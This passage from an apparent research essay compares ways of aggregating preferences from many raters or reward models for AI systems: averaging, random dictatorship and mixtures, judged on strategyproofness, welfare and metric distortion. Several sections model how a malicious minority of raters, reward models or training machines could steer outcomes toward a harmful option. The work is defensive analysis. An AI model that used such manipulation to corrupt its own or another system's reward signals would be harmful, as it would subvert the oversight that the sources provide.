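The minority's influence is always less than its 30% share, and it is smallest when the minority disagrees most with the majority. If their arrows are nearly opposite, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the sum and barely changes its direction.

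The minority does even worse if both groups report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in exactly the same direction as the majority's true arrow. For example, the best report for a 10% minority is at right angles to the majority's true arrow, and the majority cancels its effect by tilting its own report 6.4 degrees the other way. In any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own, the majority wins every disputed case.

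Such an equilibrium does not always exist. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, the minority can always pull the average away from the majority's arrow, the majority can always pull it back, and the reports never settle. This happens when the groups are at least about 155 degrees apart for a minority of 30%, or at least about 125 degrees apart for a minority of 45%.

Feffer and colleagues argue that these results hold even if members of a group don't collude, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. They only sketch the argument, and it requires a lot of strategic skill from people answering 13 dilemmas on a website. The results for honest reports don't depend on this argument.

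Feffer and colleagues say random dictatorship "solves all problems related to averaging aggregation". It is strategyproof and gives the minority its proportional share at any angle between the two groups' preferences. They still hesitate to recommend it, citing Gibbard's objection to its reliance on chance and Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", which they think may include the ethics of self-driving cars. In a later summary, they add that participants may not like having a stranger decide for them, even if the method is mathematically fair. They suggest that voting may need to be combined with discussion between the groups.

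#### The same limit for a saboteur

The minority in this model has sincere views, so its lack of influence looks like a fault in averaging. If the minority is malicious, its lack of influence protects everyone else.

Feffer and colleagues calculate the furthest that a minority can turn the average. The majority contributes an arrow of length 1 − α. The minority adds an arrow of length α in whatever direction it likes, so the sum ends somewhere on a circle of radius α around the tip of the majority's arrow. The direction changes most when the sum just grazes the edge of that circle, and the angle is then

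arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

For a minority of 10%, this angle is 6.4 degrees. Dividing by 180 gives 3.5%, the largest share of comparisons the minority can reverse under averaging. Under the lottery, the same minority could report the exact opposite of the majority's arrow and reverse the 10% of comparisons in which it is drawn. For a minority of 20%, the figures are 8% under averaging and 20% under the lottery, and for 40% they are 23% and 40%.

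The difference in honest welfare is larger still. A small turn reverses only the comparisons that the honest sources consider nearly even, while the lottery reverses important and trivial ones alike. Suppose we weight each comparison by how much it matters to the honest sources, and score the result from 0 if they never get the option they prefer to 1 if they always do. In this model, an arrow at an angle θ to theirs scores (1 + cos θ)/2. A turn of 6.4 degrees therefore lowers honest welfare from 1 to 0.997, while the lottery lowers it to 0.90.

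Some writers would still choose proportional influence on principle. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) suggests "Proportional Say" for moral theories that have no common scale, so that a theory's influence depends only on the credence in it. The lottery follows this rule, although the paper warns that voting by chance has significant issues of its own. Proportional Say is harder to accept for anonymous raters than for moral theories, because a designer who can't tell a sincere minority from a hostile one has to give both the same influence. Under the lottery, a hostile tenth of the raters has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome.

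### When honest sources cancel out

So far the honest sources have all had the same arrow. If they disagree, their arrows partly cancel, which leaves less for a saboteur to overcome. Let L be the length of the honest sources' average arrow. It is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they cancel completely. The honest sources then contribute an arrow of length (1 − ε)L to the sum, and the furthest that malicious sources can turn it is

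arcsin(ε/((1 − ε)L)).

If ε is at least as large as (1 − ε)L, the malicious sources can point the sum in any direction. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives:

| L | Largest turn | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4° | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.8° | 7% |
| 0.36 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.2 | 34° | 19% |
| 0.11 or less | any | up to 100% |

Averaging protects better than the lottery when L is above about 0.36, and worse when L is below it.

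Suppose half the honest sources want a chatbot to be blunt and half want it to hedge. Each puts a weight of 0.995 on this dispute and only 0.1 on avoiding useless answers, so each source's arrow has length 1. The two halves cancel on bluntness, leaving an average arrow of length 0.1 that points away from useless answers. The honest sources hold 90% of the total weight, so they contribute 0.09 in that direction. Malicious sources with the other 10% can point their arrows directly toward useless answers and contribute 0.10. The weighted average then ranks the more useless answer higher in every comparison.

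The honest sources all told the truth, but their influence almost entirely cancelled out because they opposed each other. On the scale above, honest welfare is 0.45 under averaging and 0.50 under the lottery. The best achievable is only 0.55, because no single chatbot could satisfy both halves. The lottery's small advantage is typical of cancellation. When honest sources are so divided that a malicious tenth can outweigh them, their average welfare doesn't vary much with the outcome, although individual sources may gain or lose a great deal.

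#### Large populations

Cancellation also means that a tiny fraction of a large population can be decisive. Suppose a million people choose between two options, and each is equally likely to prefer either. The typical gap between the two totals is the square root of a million, or 1,000 votes. If 1,000 saboteurs join and vote together, their side wins about 84% of the time, and with 2,000 it wins about 98% of the time. Under the lottery, their chance of deciding the outcome would only be about 0.1% or 0.2%, the same as their share of the voters.

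Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, prove something similar for elections with any fixed number of candidates. They assume that:

- the rule treats all voters alike and involves no chance
- voters' rankings are independent draws from one distribution, in which every ranking is possible
- every candidate has a real chance of winning

With n voters, a coalition whose size is a large enough multiple of √n can then almost always elect any candidate it likes. Under nearly all common voting rules, a coalition whose size is a small enough multiple of √n can almost never change the result. Between these extremes, the coalition's power grows smoothly with its size. Under single transferable voting, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out in each round, and those votes pass to the voters' next choices. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability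 of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports that a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time under this rule.

These results matter less if the designer mainly worries about an option like Z, which has no real chance of winning among honest voters and so falls outside the theorem. Mossel and colleagues note that electing such a candidate would require a coalition of a fixed fraction of the voters, however many there are. A coalition of √n voters can still decide close contests, but the honest voters lose little on average in those.

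Real people's preferences are also less evenly divided than coin flips. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a preference model to each person in four datasets and measured the average majority margin, the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a comparison. The margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. In a majority vote, saboteurs can overturn a margin of m among honest voters once they hold more than m/(1 + m) of all votes.

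| What people were judging | Average margin | Malicious share needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 0.41 | 29% |
| Where to send donated food | 0.52 | 34% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 38% |
| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 40% |

If a tenth of voters were malicious, they could overturn a majority only where the margin among honest voters was below 0.11. The figures here are averages, so some comparisons in each set may well be that close. Still, judging by these averages, honest people seem to agree enough on most questions for a majority vote to withstand a small malicious group.

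#### Disagreement among honest machines

Disagreement causes similar problems in distributed learning, where many machines train one model and some of them may send false updates. Each honest machine calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model to fit that machine's data better. The goal is to find the model that best fits the honest machines' data on average, without knowing which machines are honest. Earlier work had put the limit on malicious machines at one half, since no method can give a useful guarantee when half or more are malicious.

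Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the limit is lower when the honest machines have different data. They use a number B to describe how fast the spread of the honest gradients can grow as the average gradient grows. Every method fails once the malicious share reaches

1/(2 + B²).

This is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1, and one sixth when B is 2.

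The proof describes two situations in which the machines' reports are identical. One group of machines has data that favour a model at some point z. A second group of the same size has data that favour a model at 0, and the remaining machines' data favour 0 only weakly. The first group is malicious in one situation and the second group in the other. Any model that suits the honest machines in one situation is bad for them in the other, and if B is large enough for the given malicious share, the error can grow without limit. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) explains the error similarly. Because honest machines differ, two problems can have different solutions, and malicious machines can make the two problems look the same.

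Choosing a model at random would not help much. Every model does badly in at least one of the two situations, so a random choice can at best halve the expected error in the worse situation. This is consistent with the lottery's limit of ε, which is measured against the lottery's own result without saboteurs, not against the best model for the honest sources.

The theorem describes the worst case, and methods often do better. In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained a simple regression model with seven honest machines and three malicious ones, giving each honest machine one data point that no other machine had. A method based on trimmed means still worked under four well-known attacks.

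#### Many small blocs

The lottery has its clearest advantage when honest sources are fragmented and exaggerate. Suppose ten honest blocs hold 9% of the weight each, and malicious sources hold the other 10%. Each honest bloc scores a different favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. Under capped averaging, each of these favourites scores 0.09 and Z scores 0.10, so Z wins outright.

The harm depends on what the blocs truly want. If each bloc values only its own favourite, any favourite has an honest welfare of only 0.1. Averaging loses all of that, which is still within the guaranteed limit of ε/(1 − ε), and the lottery achieves only 0.09.

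Now suppose each bloc's true score for any other bloc's favourite is 0.8, and it reported 0 only to help its own favourite. Every favourite then has honest welfare of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Averaging still picks Z, so the honest sources get 0. Under the lottery they get 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74. The guarantee for capped averaging doesn't apply, because it requires truthful scores.

With truthful scores, every favourite would total about 0.74 and beat Z. Even if the blocs kept exaggerating, two of them could defeat Z by agreeing to back the same option, because their combined 0.18 is more than Z's 0.10. But they would have to notice the danger in time, and saboteurs who report last can hide it until the blocs have reported. A designer who expects many small groups to exaggerate without coordinating is therefore safer with the lottery than with capped averaging. Random Referee would be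 safer still if the blocs named their true favourites, since Z's chance of winning would again be only 2.8%.

### When the designer doesn't know ε

The lottery can also do better even when the honest sources agree completely. Suppose they all score X at 1 and Z at 0. Capped averaging then loses nothing if ε is below one half and everything if it is above. The lottery loses ε either way.

Imagine that a company uses ten reward models of equal weight, and six of them come from one supplier. There is a 20% chance that the supplier is hostile and all six are malicious. Otherwise every model is honest. The expected losses are

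averaging: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20
lottery: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The highest median and the majority vote would also lose 0.20, because six hostile models out of ten are a majority.

The expected adversarial share in this example is 0.12. If malicious sources always held 12% of the weight, the lottery would still lose 0.12, but averaging would lose nothing. When honest sources agree, the lottery's expected loss depends only on the average of ε, while averaging's depends on the chance that ε exceeds one half. The lottery therefore does better when malicious sources are likely to appear together in large numbers, as they might if many sources share a supplier. Averaging does better when a few malicious sources are almost always present but a majority is very unlikely.

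The lottery's gain from this is limited. If malicious sources hold more than half the weight with probability p, the average value of ε must be more than p/2. So in this unanimous case, the lottery's expected loss is more than half of averaging's. A similar limit holds when honest sources disagree but report truthfully. Capped averaging loses at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half, and at most 1 otherwise. Neither bound exceeds 2ε, so its expected loss is at most twice the average value of ε, whatever the designer believes about the number of saboteurs.

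No such limit applies in the other direction. When ε is known to be 12%, for example, the lottery loses a substantial amount while averaging loses nothing. Uncertainty about ε is therefore a weaker reason to choose the lottery than fragmentation combined with exaggeration, where averaging lost 0.82 and the lottery lost about 0.08.

### Irreversible decisions and repeated draws

When an outcome is irreversible, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the expected loss. Under random dictatorship, this chance depends on how often the designer draws a value source.

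Suppose an AI system faces ten decisions, each with one disastrous option, and each draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking a malicious source. The designer could draw one source to make all ten decisions, or draw again for each decision. If the decisions are about how to use a resource such as money or computing power, the designer could instead give each source control of a share proportional to its weight.

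| Method | Average loss to saboteurs | Chance that saboteurs control everything | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once | One decision in ten | 10% | 10% |
| Draw for each decision | One decision in ten | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Divide resources in proportion | A tenth of the resources | 0 | 0 or 100% |

Drawing a new value source for each decision suits small, separate harms, but it is far worse than drawing once if a single disaster would ruin everything. After 100 decisions, the chance of having avoided disaster is less than 1 in 30,000. To keep the total risk over ten draws below 1%, the designer would need ε to be below about 0.1%.

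Drawing once keeps the risk at 10% no matter how many decisions follow. But a malicious source that wins the draw can cause several disasters, or a lot of lesser damage that other sources would have prevented if there had been later draws.

In a model by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a developer can run the lottery without a visible draw by building it into a single AI system, whose answers already vary at random. Each person's expected welfare is then the same as under the lottery, or as close to it as the developer wants. This spreads a saboteur's influence across many answers, but it doesn't protect anyone from a single disastrous one, because expected welfare is an average over all the questions that users ask.

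According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in something like this way, splitting donations among charities based on their credence in the moral theories that recommend each one. Whether dividing resources is safe when a source may be hostile depends on how much harm that source can do with its share. A saboteur who controls a tenth of a charity's budget can waste only that tenth, but one who controls a tenth of a laboratory's budget might be able to release a dangerous pathogen. In that case, dividing the budget would guarantee the saboteur the means to do it. The method also can't help with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to release a model.

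Under capped averaging, the risk doesn't build up in the same way across repeated decisions. If every honest source scores the disastrous option at 0 and some other option at 1, saboteurs with less than half the weight lose every time. A veto before each draw would give the lottery similar protection, provided the honest sources recognise the disaster in advance.

Repeated draws also remove the lottery's advantage when ε is uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that one hostile supplier controls six of the ten reward models, averaging has a 20% chance of at least one disaster in ten decisions. Drawing a model for each decision gives a chance of 0.2 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰), which is also about 20%. Drawing once for all ten decisions lowers the chance to 12%, but in that 12% of cases a hostile model makes every decision.

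## What the lottery costs when every source is honest

Using the lottery to protect against malicious sources lowers welfare even if none ever appears. In the ten-source example, the nine honest sources get 0.556 from the lottery and 0.80 from averaging. In the worst case the gap can be much larger. The lottery's welfare ratio, its share of the best achievable welfare in that case, can be very low or fairly high, depending on what we assume about the scores.

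### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Suppose the menu has 11 options and the sources form ten equal blocs. Each bloc scores its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise C at 0.99, and everything else at about 0. C then has an honest welfare of 0.99, while every other option has 0.10 because only one bloc favours it. Unless the blocs bargain before the draw, the lottery always picks one of these other options, so it achieves 0.10 when 0.99 was available. With m options and m − 1 blocs, the lottery achieves about 1/(m − 1) of the best available welfare.

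It can't get much lower than that. If a share pⱼ of the sources ranks option j first, the lottery picks j with probability pⱼ, and at least that share of the sources then gets a score of 1. Expected honest welfare is therefore at least

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ².

This sum is smallest when all the shares are equal, and it is then 1/m.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, who use 0-to-1 scores and assume many voters, give the lottery a welfare ratio of order 1/m, meaning that on long menus the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/m, up to a constant factor. They point out that picking an option at random, without looking at any ballots, also has a ratio of order 1/m. In the ten-bloc case, the random pick does better than the lottery, with an expected welfare of 0.18, because it sometimes lands on C.

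In this case, capped averaging would still choose C if malicious sources held a tenth of the weight. C would have a total of 0.891, and no other option could get above 0.19.

### Strategyproof rules that lose less

Some of this loss can be avoided without giving up strategyproofness. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen propose a mechanism that picks an option at random with probability 3/4. Otherwise it draws a source and picks at random among that source's √m favourite options, rounded down. They prove a welfare ratio of at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4). Picking from all the options does well enough when the best option isn't very good or when sources like many options. Otherwise, many sources must rank the best option near the top, and picking from a source's favourites finds it often enough.

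*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) improves on this with another mixture. Half the time, the mixture runs random dictatorship, and otherwise it draws a source and picks at random among that source's top m^(1/3) options, again rounded down. Its ratio is of order m^(−2/3).

The table applies these rules to two cases with 11 options. In the second case, every source scores the same option at 1 and the others at about 0.

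| Rule | Ten blocs and a compromise | Everyone wants the same option | Order of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1/m |
| Any option at random | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1/m |
| Mixture using the top √m | 0.23 | 0.15 | m^(−3/4) |
| Mixture using the top m^(1/3) | 0.32 | 0.75 | m^(−2/3) |
| Averaging honest scores | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

The last column describes long menus and can mislead for short ones. The guarantee of 0.37 × m^(−3/4) is better than 1/m only with more than about 53 options. With fewer than eight options, m^(1/3) rounds down to 1, and Lee's mixture is just random dictatorship.

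Both mixtures give up ex post efficiency, as Gibbard's theorem implies they must, so they waste welfare when everyone agrees. But Lee's mixture keeps the lottery's protection against sabotage, because a source's report still matters only when the rule draws that source. Lee's mixture looks better than the plain lottery when the menu is long and sources probably share some good second choices.

#### Why long menus are hard for every such rule

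Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can beat order m^(−2/3). In a version of their bad case with 1,001 options, a thousand sources each score a different option at 1 and everything else at 0. Another hundred sources all score option X at almost 1, but each scores ten other options very slightly higher, a different ten for each source. X's total score is then about 100, and no other option's is much above 2.

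Gibbard's theorem means we need to check only rules that use one source and rules that choose between only two options. We can also assume that the rule treats all sources alike and all options alike, since shuffling their names beforehand never makes its worst case worse. A rule that uses one source has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing one of the hundred. It then can't give X a better chance than any of the ten options ranked above X, or the source would gain by swapping X with one of them. So X has at most a 1 in 121 chance of winning. A rule that chooses between two random options is even less likely to pick X. Either way, the expected total is less than 3% of the best.

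The same limit applies to rules that use scores but consult only one source. Lee writes as if this settled the whole question, which goes too far, because a rule could combine scores from several sources. For rules of that kind there is only a much weaker limit, a welfare ratio of 0.94. The proof takes three sources:

| | P | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
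| Source 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |

To achieve 94% of the best total, a rule has to pick C at least 54% of the time, which gives source 1 an expected score of at most 0.838. If source 1 instead claims that C is worth almost nothing to it, P has the highest reported total, at 2 compared with about 1.6 for C. A rule that still achieves 94% must then mostly pick P, which gives source 1 at least 0.88 by its true scores. Source 1 gets a higher expected score by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

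Nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.94 and m^(−2/3) a better rule could close. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that if sources may score several options equally, the upper bound for every strategyproof rule falls very slowly towards zero as the number of options grows.

#### Three options

On short menus the figures are much less alarming. With three options and many voters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find these welfare ratios:

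| Strategyproof rule | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Any option at random | 1/3 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/2 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 1/2 |
| Best ranking-based rule that consults one source | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best ranking-based rule of any kind | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| A rule that uses one source's scores | above 0.660 |

The rule behind the 0.610 figure takes the drawn source's favourite about half the time, and otherwise flips a coin between its top two.

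The rule in the last row shows how scores can matter without giving anyone a reason to lie. It runs random dictatorship 29% of the time. The rest of the time it uses the "quadratic lottery" of Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz, which draws a source and looks at its reported score a for its second choice. The source's favourite wins with probability (4 − a²)/6, its second choice with probability (1 + 2a)/6, and its last choice with probability (1 − a)²/6. If the source's true score for its second choice is s, its expected score is

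(4 + s + s² − (a − s)²)/6,

which is highest when a = s. So the source should tell the truth, and the second choice wins more often the more the source likes it.

To keep sources honest, this rule has to give some chance to a source's last choice. A source that cares only about its favourite gets its worst option one time in six. If that option is like Z in the ten-source example, honest sources would themselves be giving it a chance of being chosen, so this rule suits only menus without a disastrous option.

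### The choice of scale

All these figures assume that every source's lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. Lee shows that if scores only have to lie somewhere in that range, no ranking-based rule does better in the worst case than picking an option uniformly at random. Suppose there are m options and m sources, and each source ranks a different option first. One source scores its favourite at 1, and all the other scores are close to 0. That favourite then has nearly all of the total score, but the rankings don't reveal which source gave the 1. Any ranking-based rule must give some option a probability of 1/m or less, and that option could be the favourite scored at 1.

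If each source's scores are instead scaled to sum to 1, the best ranking-based lotteries have a welfare ratio of order 1/√m. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple rule that nearly achieves this. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks an option with probability proportional to its total points, where each source gives its first choice 1 point, its second 1/2, its third 1/3 and so on. The points method is equivalent to drawing a source at random and taking its kth choice with probability proportional to 1/k, so the rule is strategyproof. The paper also reports that the best strategyproof lotteries on this scale come close to the best ranking-based rules of any kind.

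Random dictatorship does far worse here. A source that likes many options a little may score its favourite barely above 1/m, so we learn little about an option's value from knowing that it is somebody's favourite. A theorem in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) implies that random dictatorship's ratio on this scale is no better than order 1/(m√m). Ignoring constants, that bound is 0.1% with 100 options, compared with 10% for the best ranking-based lottery.

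So strategyproofness is not what makes the lottery expensive on this scale. What makes it expensive is that it looks only at first choices.

### Sources and options in a space of distances

Random dictatorship has a much better guarantee in the distance model that Fain and colleagues used for Random Referee, where the distance between a source and an option measures how bad the option is for that source. Anshelevich and Postl prove in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) that with n sources, the expected total distance from the sources to the chosen option is at most 3 − 2/n times the lowest possible total. This bound doesn't depend on the number of options.

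The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the fact that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let X be the best option overall and Y the favourite of some source i.

1. Source i is at least as close to Y as to X, so the distance from X to Y is at most twice the distance from i to X.
2. If the lottery picks Y, every other source is worse off than under X by at most the distance from X to Y.
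3. Averaged over the draw, this extra cost is therefore at most twice X's average cost, which makes three times in all.

The drawn source itself is no worse off than under X, and allowing for that gives the 2/n.

The bound is tight. Suppose X and W are a distance of 1 apart. Nine sources sit exactly at X, and a tenth sits halfway between the two and very slightly prefers W. The average distance from the sources is 0.05 for X and 0.95 for W. The lottery picks W a tenth of the time, so its expected average distance is 0.14, or 2.8 times the minimum. This ratio is large only because X is nearly perfect. If we score each option as 1 minus its average distance, the lottery gets 0.86 and X gets 0.95. Ratios of distance and ratios of welfare therefore aren't comparable, and a "3" in this model can be a milder result than a "1/2" in the welfare model.

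The tenth source is also almost indifferent. Anshelevich and Postl show that if every source's favourite is at most α times as far away as its second choice, the bound falls to 2 + α − 2/n. If every source is at distance 0 from its favourite, α is 0 and the lottery's expected total distance is less than twice the minimum.

#### How much better can other rules do?

No ranking-based rule that avoids chance can guarantee less than three times the minimum cost. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains why with an example in which two sources disagree about two options. One source may be located at its favourite option and the other halfway between the two, but the rankings are the same whichever source is in the middle. The wrong choice has three times the cost of the right one, and a coin toss has twice the cost on average. The lottery's guarantee therefore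 matches that of the best rules without chance, although the lottery uses only each source's favourite. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) shows that no rule using only favourites can guarantee better than 3 − 2/m times the minimum cost.

Randomized rules that use full rankings can do better. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) was the first to get distortion below 3, reaching 2.753. In 2026 the figure fell to 2.5, then to 2.1441 with Shah's rule and to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). By November, *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) had put the best possible figure between 2.1126 and 2.1246. The lower bound comes from *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021).

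The newest rules come from an imaginary game. A defender chooses a lottery over the options and draws two options from it, for example. An attacker names one option, and a randomly drawn source picks its favourite of the three. The defender chooses the lottery that makes the attacker's option least likely to win, and the rule then draws the actual winner once from that lottery. Cai and colleagues prove that the cost of the two-draw version is at most 7/3 (about 2.33) times the minimum. They get 2.1248 by replacing the number of draws with a more flexible formula.

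These improvements weaken the incentive to report honestly. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) proves that no strategyproof ranking-based rule can guarantee better than 7/3 (about 2.33), even when the space is a flat plane. Under any ranking-based rule with a bound of 2.12, sources can therefore sometimes gain by lying. A strategyproof ranking-based rule could at best lower the lottery's bound of 3 to 7/3.

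When all the points lie on a line, Feldman and colleagues give a strategyproof rule with a bound of 2. It draws one of the sources' favourites at random, with a higher probability for those near the middle. No strategyproof rule can do better on a line, even if sources report their exact positions. Without the strategyproofness requirement, a rule could use those positions to make the best choice every time.

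It is also unclear how well the new rules limit the influence of a single source. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (2026) examines whether a rule can achieve distortion below 3 and still limit how far one voter can change the outcome.

For repeated decisions, the bound of 3 depends on whether the rule keeps its first source or draws a new one each round. *Stay or Switch?* (2026) studies this problem with options that arrive over time. If the rule draws a new source each round, its cost after T rounds can be close to 2T − 1 times the minimum. If it keeps its first source, the bound is still 3, or 5 if an adversary chooses the later options after learning which source was drawn.

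### Why the two models disagree

The triangle inequality rules out the ten-bloc case. If distance is 1 minus the score, each bloc is at distance 0 from its own favourite and 0.01 from C. The route from one bloc to another bloc's favourite, through C and the other bloc, is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02, so the direct distance can't be more than that. Every bloc would have to score every other bloc's favourite at 0.98 or higher, and the lottery would lose almost nothing.

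The distance model assumes that two sources that both like the same option can't disagree much about any other option. The ten-source example breaks this assumption too. P-supporters and Q-supporters are each 0.2 away from C, so P-supporters should be at most 0.4 away from Q, but they score Q at 0.1, which puts them 0.9 away.

The distance model also puts all sources on a common scale. Shah notes that it needs no rescaling because all the costs are distances in one space. This is convenient for a proof, but it assumes the problem of comparing sources is already solved.

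I expect the distance model to fit an AI system when options differ by degrees and sources dislike an option more the further it is from what they want. The bluntness, length and caution of a chatbot's answers are plausible examples. Menus like these are often enormous, and nearly every source may have a slightly different favourite. The 1/m bound then guarantees almost nothing, but it is far too pessimistic, because one source's favourite will be close to many others'.

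The model fits badly when sources have prohibitions. In the medicine example from *Moral Uncertainty*, option B is only slightly wrong according to both theories, while each theory's favourite is extremely wrong according to the other. No arrangement of points can represent this pattern. Moral theories often disagree this way, as do people with different red lines. For these sources, the 0-to-1 model is the safer guide. A designer who has trial scores on a common scale can check how often the scores violate the triangle inequality.

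If the designer still can't tell whether distances or scores that sum to 1 fit better, *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* shows that a single rule can do nearly as well as possible for both. But such a rule needs more of each ranking than just the favourite.

### Worst cases and the wrong benchmark

A ratio of 1/m describes one unlucky pattern of scores. When all the sources agree on a favourite, the lottery loses nothing. When there are many sources and their scores are unrelated, it loses very little, because every option has about the same average. Large losses occur only when sources disagree about what is best but agree about what is nearly best. How often this happens with real sources is an empirical question that a worst-case theorem can't answer.

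For a particular group, the sum of squared shares is a more useful lower bound than 1/m, and the designer can calculate it from first choices alone. With two equal blocs, the lottery's honest welfare is at least 0.5, however many options there are. In the ten-source example, with five P-supporters and four Q-supporters, the bound is 0.506 and the actual honest welfare is 0.556.

Part of the loss also arises because rankings leave out how much each source cares, and it would remain even if no source ever considered lying. Suppose three sources rank three options P, C, Q; C, Q, P; and Q, P, C. The rankings are symmetric across the options, so a ranking-based rule that treats all sources alike and all options alike must give each option a probability of 1/3. But if the first source cares only about getting P, the second cares only about getting C, and the third is almost as happy with P as with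 Q, then P is worth about 2 in total and the others about 1 each. The rule therefore loses about a third of the welfare that choosing P would give. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use this case to show that with three voters and three options, no strategyproof ranking-based rule has a welfare ratio above 2/3.

A more serious doubt about the benchmark is that averaging finds the best option only if sources report their true scores. When all nine honest sources in the ten-source example report support only for their favourites, the result of averaging falls to 0.6, which is 0.044 better than the lottery. The gap is 0.244 when they report their true scores.

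This defence is weaker in the cases where the lottery loses most. In the ten-bloc case, nine of the ten blocs would have to score C at 0 before another option could overtake it. A bloc that helped do this would gain 0.01 if its own favourite won and lose 0.99 if another bloc's did. It has almost no reason to exaggerate, so C would probably win under averaging even if the sources were strategic. Blocs have much more reason to exaggerate when there are two or three large ones, each with a real chance of winning, but the lottery's losses are limited in those cases.

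## Whether honest reporting requires a lottery

Gibbard's theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only rule based on rankings that is both strategyproof and ex post efficient. But the theorem assumes that sources may rank the options in any order and care about them to any degree. If the designer can rule out some preferences in advance, a rule has to discourage lying only among the preferences that remain, so other rules might also qualify.

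### Sources with a clear favourite

One approach is to assume that sources strongly prefer their favourite. Lederer studies a rule that picks an option if more than half the sources name it, and otherwise picks at random, with equal probability, from the options named. The rule is strategyproof for a source if the gap between its first and second choices is at least the sum of the gaps between its second choice and each lower option. A source that scores four options 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 meets this condition, because 0.7 is more than 0.2 + 0.3.

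This rule elicits honest reports but is easy to sabotage. In the ten-source example, P has five votes out of ten, which is not a majority, so P, Q and Z each win a third of the time. Honest welfare is about 0.37, compared with 0.50 under the lottery. One saboteur among a thousand sources could have the same effect if the honest sources were evenly split between P and Q.

Other rules of this kind work only if the sources have very specific preferences. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. With three options, a strategyproof rule can always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, but only if every source values its second choice exactly halfway between its first and last. With four or more options, Lederer proves that no such rule exists for most numbers of sources, even if the designer knows the exact scores behind every ranking.

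Gibbard's conclusion also holds if there are only two kinds of source. One kind cares about almost nothing except its favourite option, and the other is nearly indifferent between its top two options but strongly dislikes the rest. A designer who can't rule out either kind is still left with the lottery.

### Preferences that add up

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead restrict the form that preferences can take. In their model, an AI system answers many questions, each of which is a choice between two responses. Each response has a list of features, such as length and bluntness, and how much a person likes a response is a weighted sum of its features. Person n's weights form a vector θₙ. If α is the first response's features minus the second's, then α·θₙ, the weighted sum of these differences, measures how strongly the person prefers the first response. A negative value means that the person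 prefers the second.

The AI system has a weight vector θ of its own. It gives the first response with probability σ(α·θ), where σ(a) = eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ) turns any number into a probability. A person's welfare is the average, over all questions, of

(α·θₙ) × (probability of the first response − ½).

A system that flips a coin for every question gives everyone a welfare of 0, so a person with negative welfare would be better off with the coin.

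Since θₙ is the same for every question, we can take it outside the average. Person n's welfare is then θₙ·ψ, where

ψ = average of α × (probability of the first response − ½).

This vector ψ, which the paper calls the system's impact, contains everything about the system that matters for anyone's welfare. Suppose that, compared with choosing by coin flip, a chatbot's choices raise bluntness by 0.3 on average and lower length by 0.1. Someone who values bluntness at 2 and length at 1 gets a welfare of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

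Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. They also prove that every impact inside the boundary of this set comes from exactly one weight vector, ignoring features that no question tests. A designer can therefore choose the impact first and then find the system that produces it. Weighted averaging, for example, averages everyone's θₙ and always gives the response that scores highest under this average.

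### Voting on each question separately

Now suppose that the sources vote on every question, and a rule turns the votes on each question into a probability. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must settle the question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. A source's welfare is a sum with one term per question, and its vote on a question affects only that question's term. Voting for the response it prefers makes each term as large as possible, so honesty also maximises the sum.

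The lottery belongs to this family. Choosing each response with probability equal to its share of the votes gives the same result, on average, as drawing a source at random and following its wishes.

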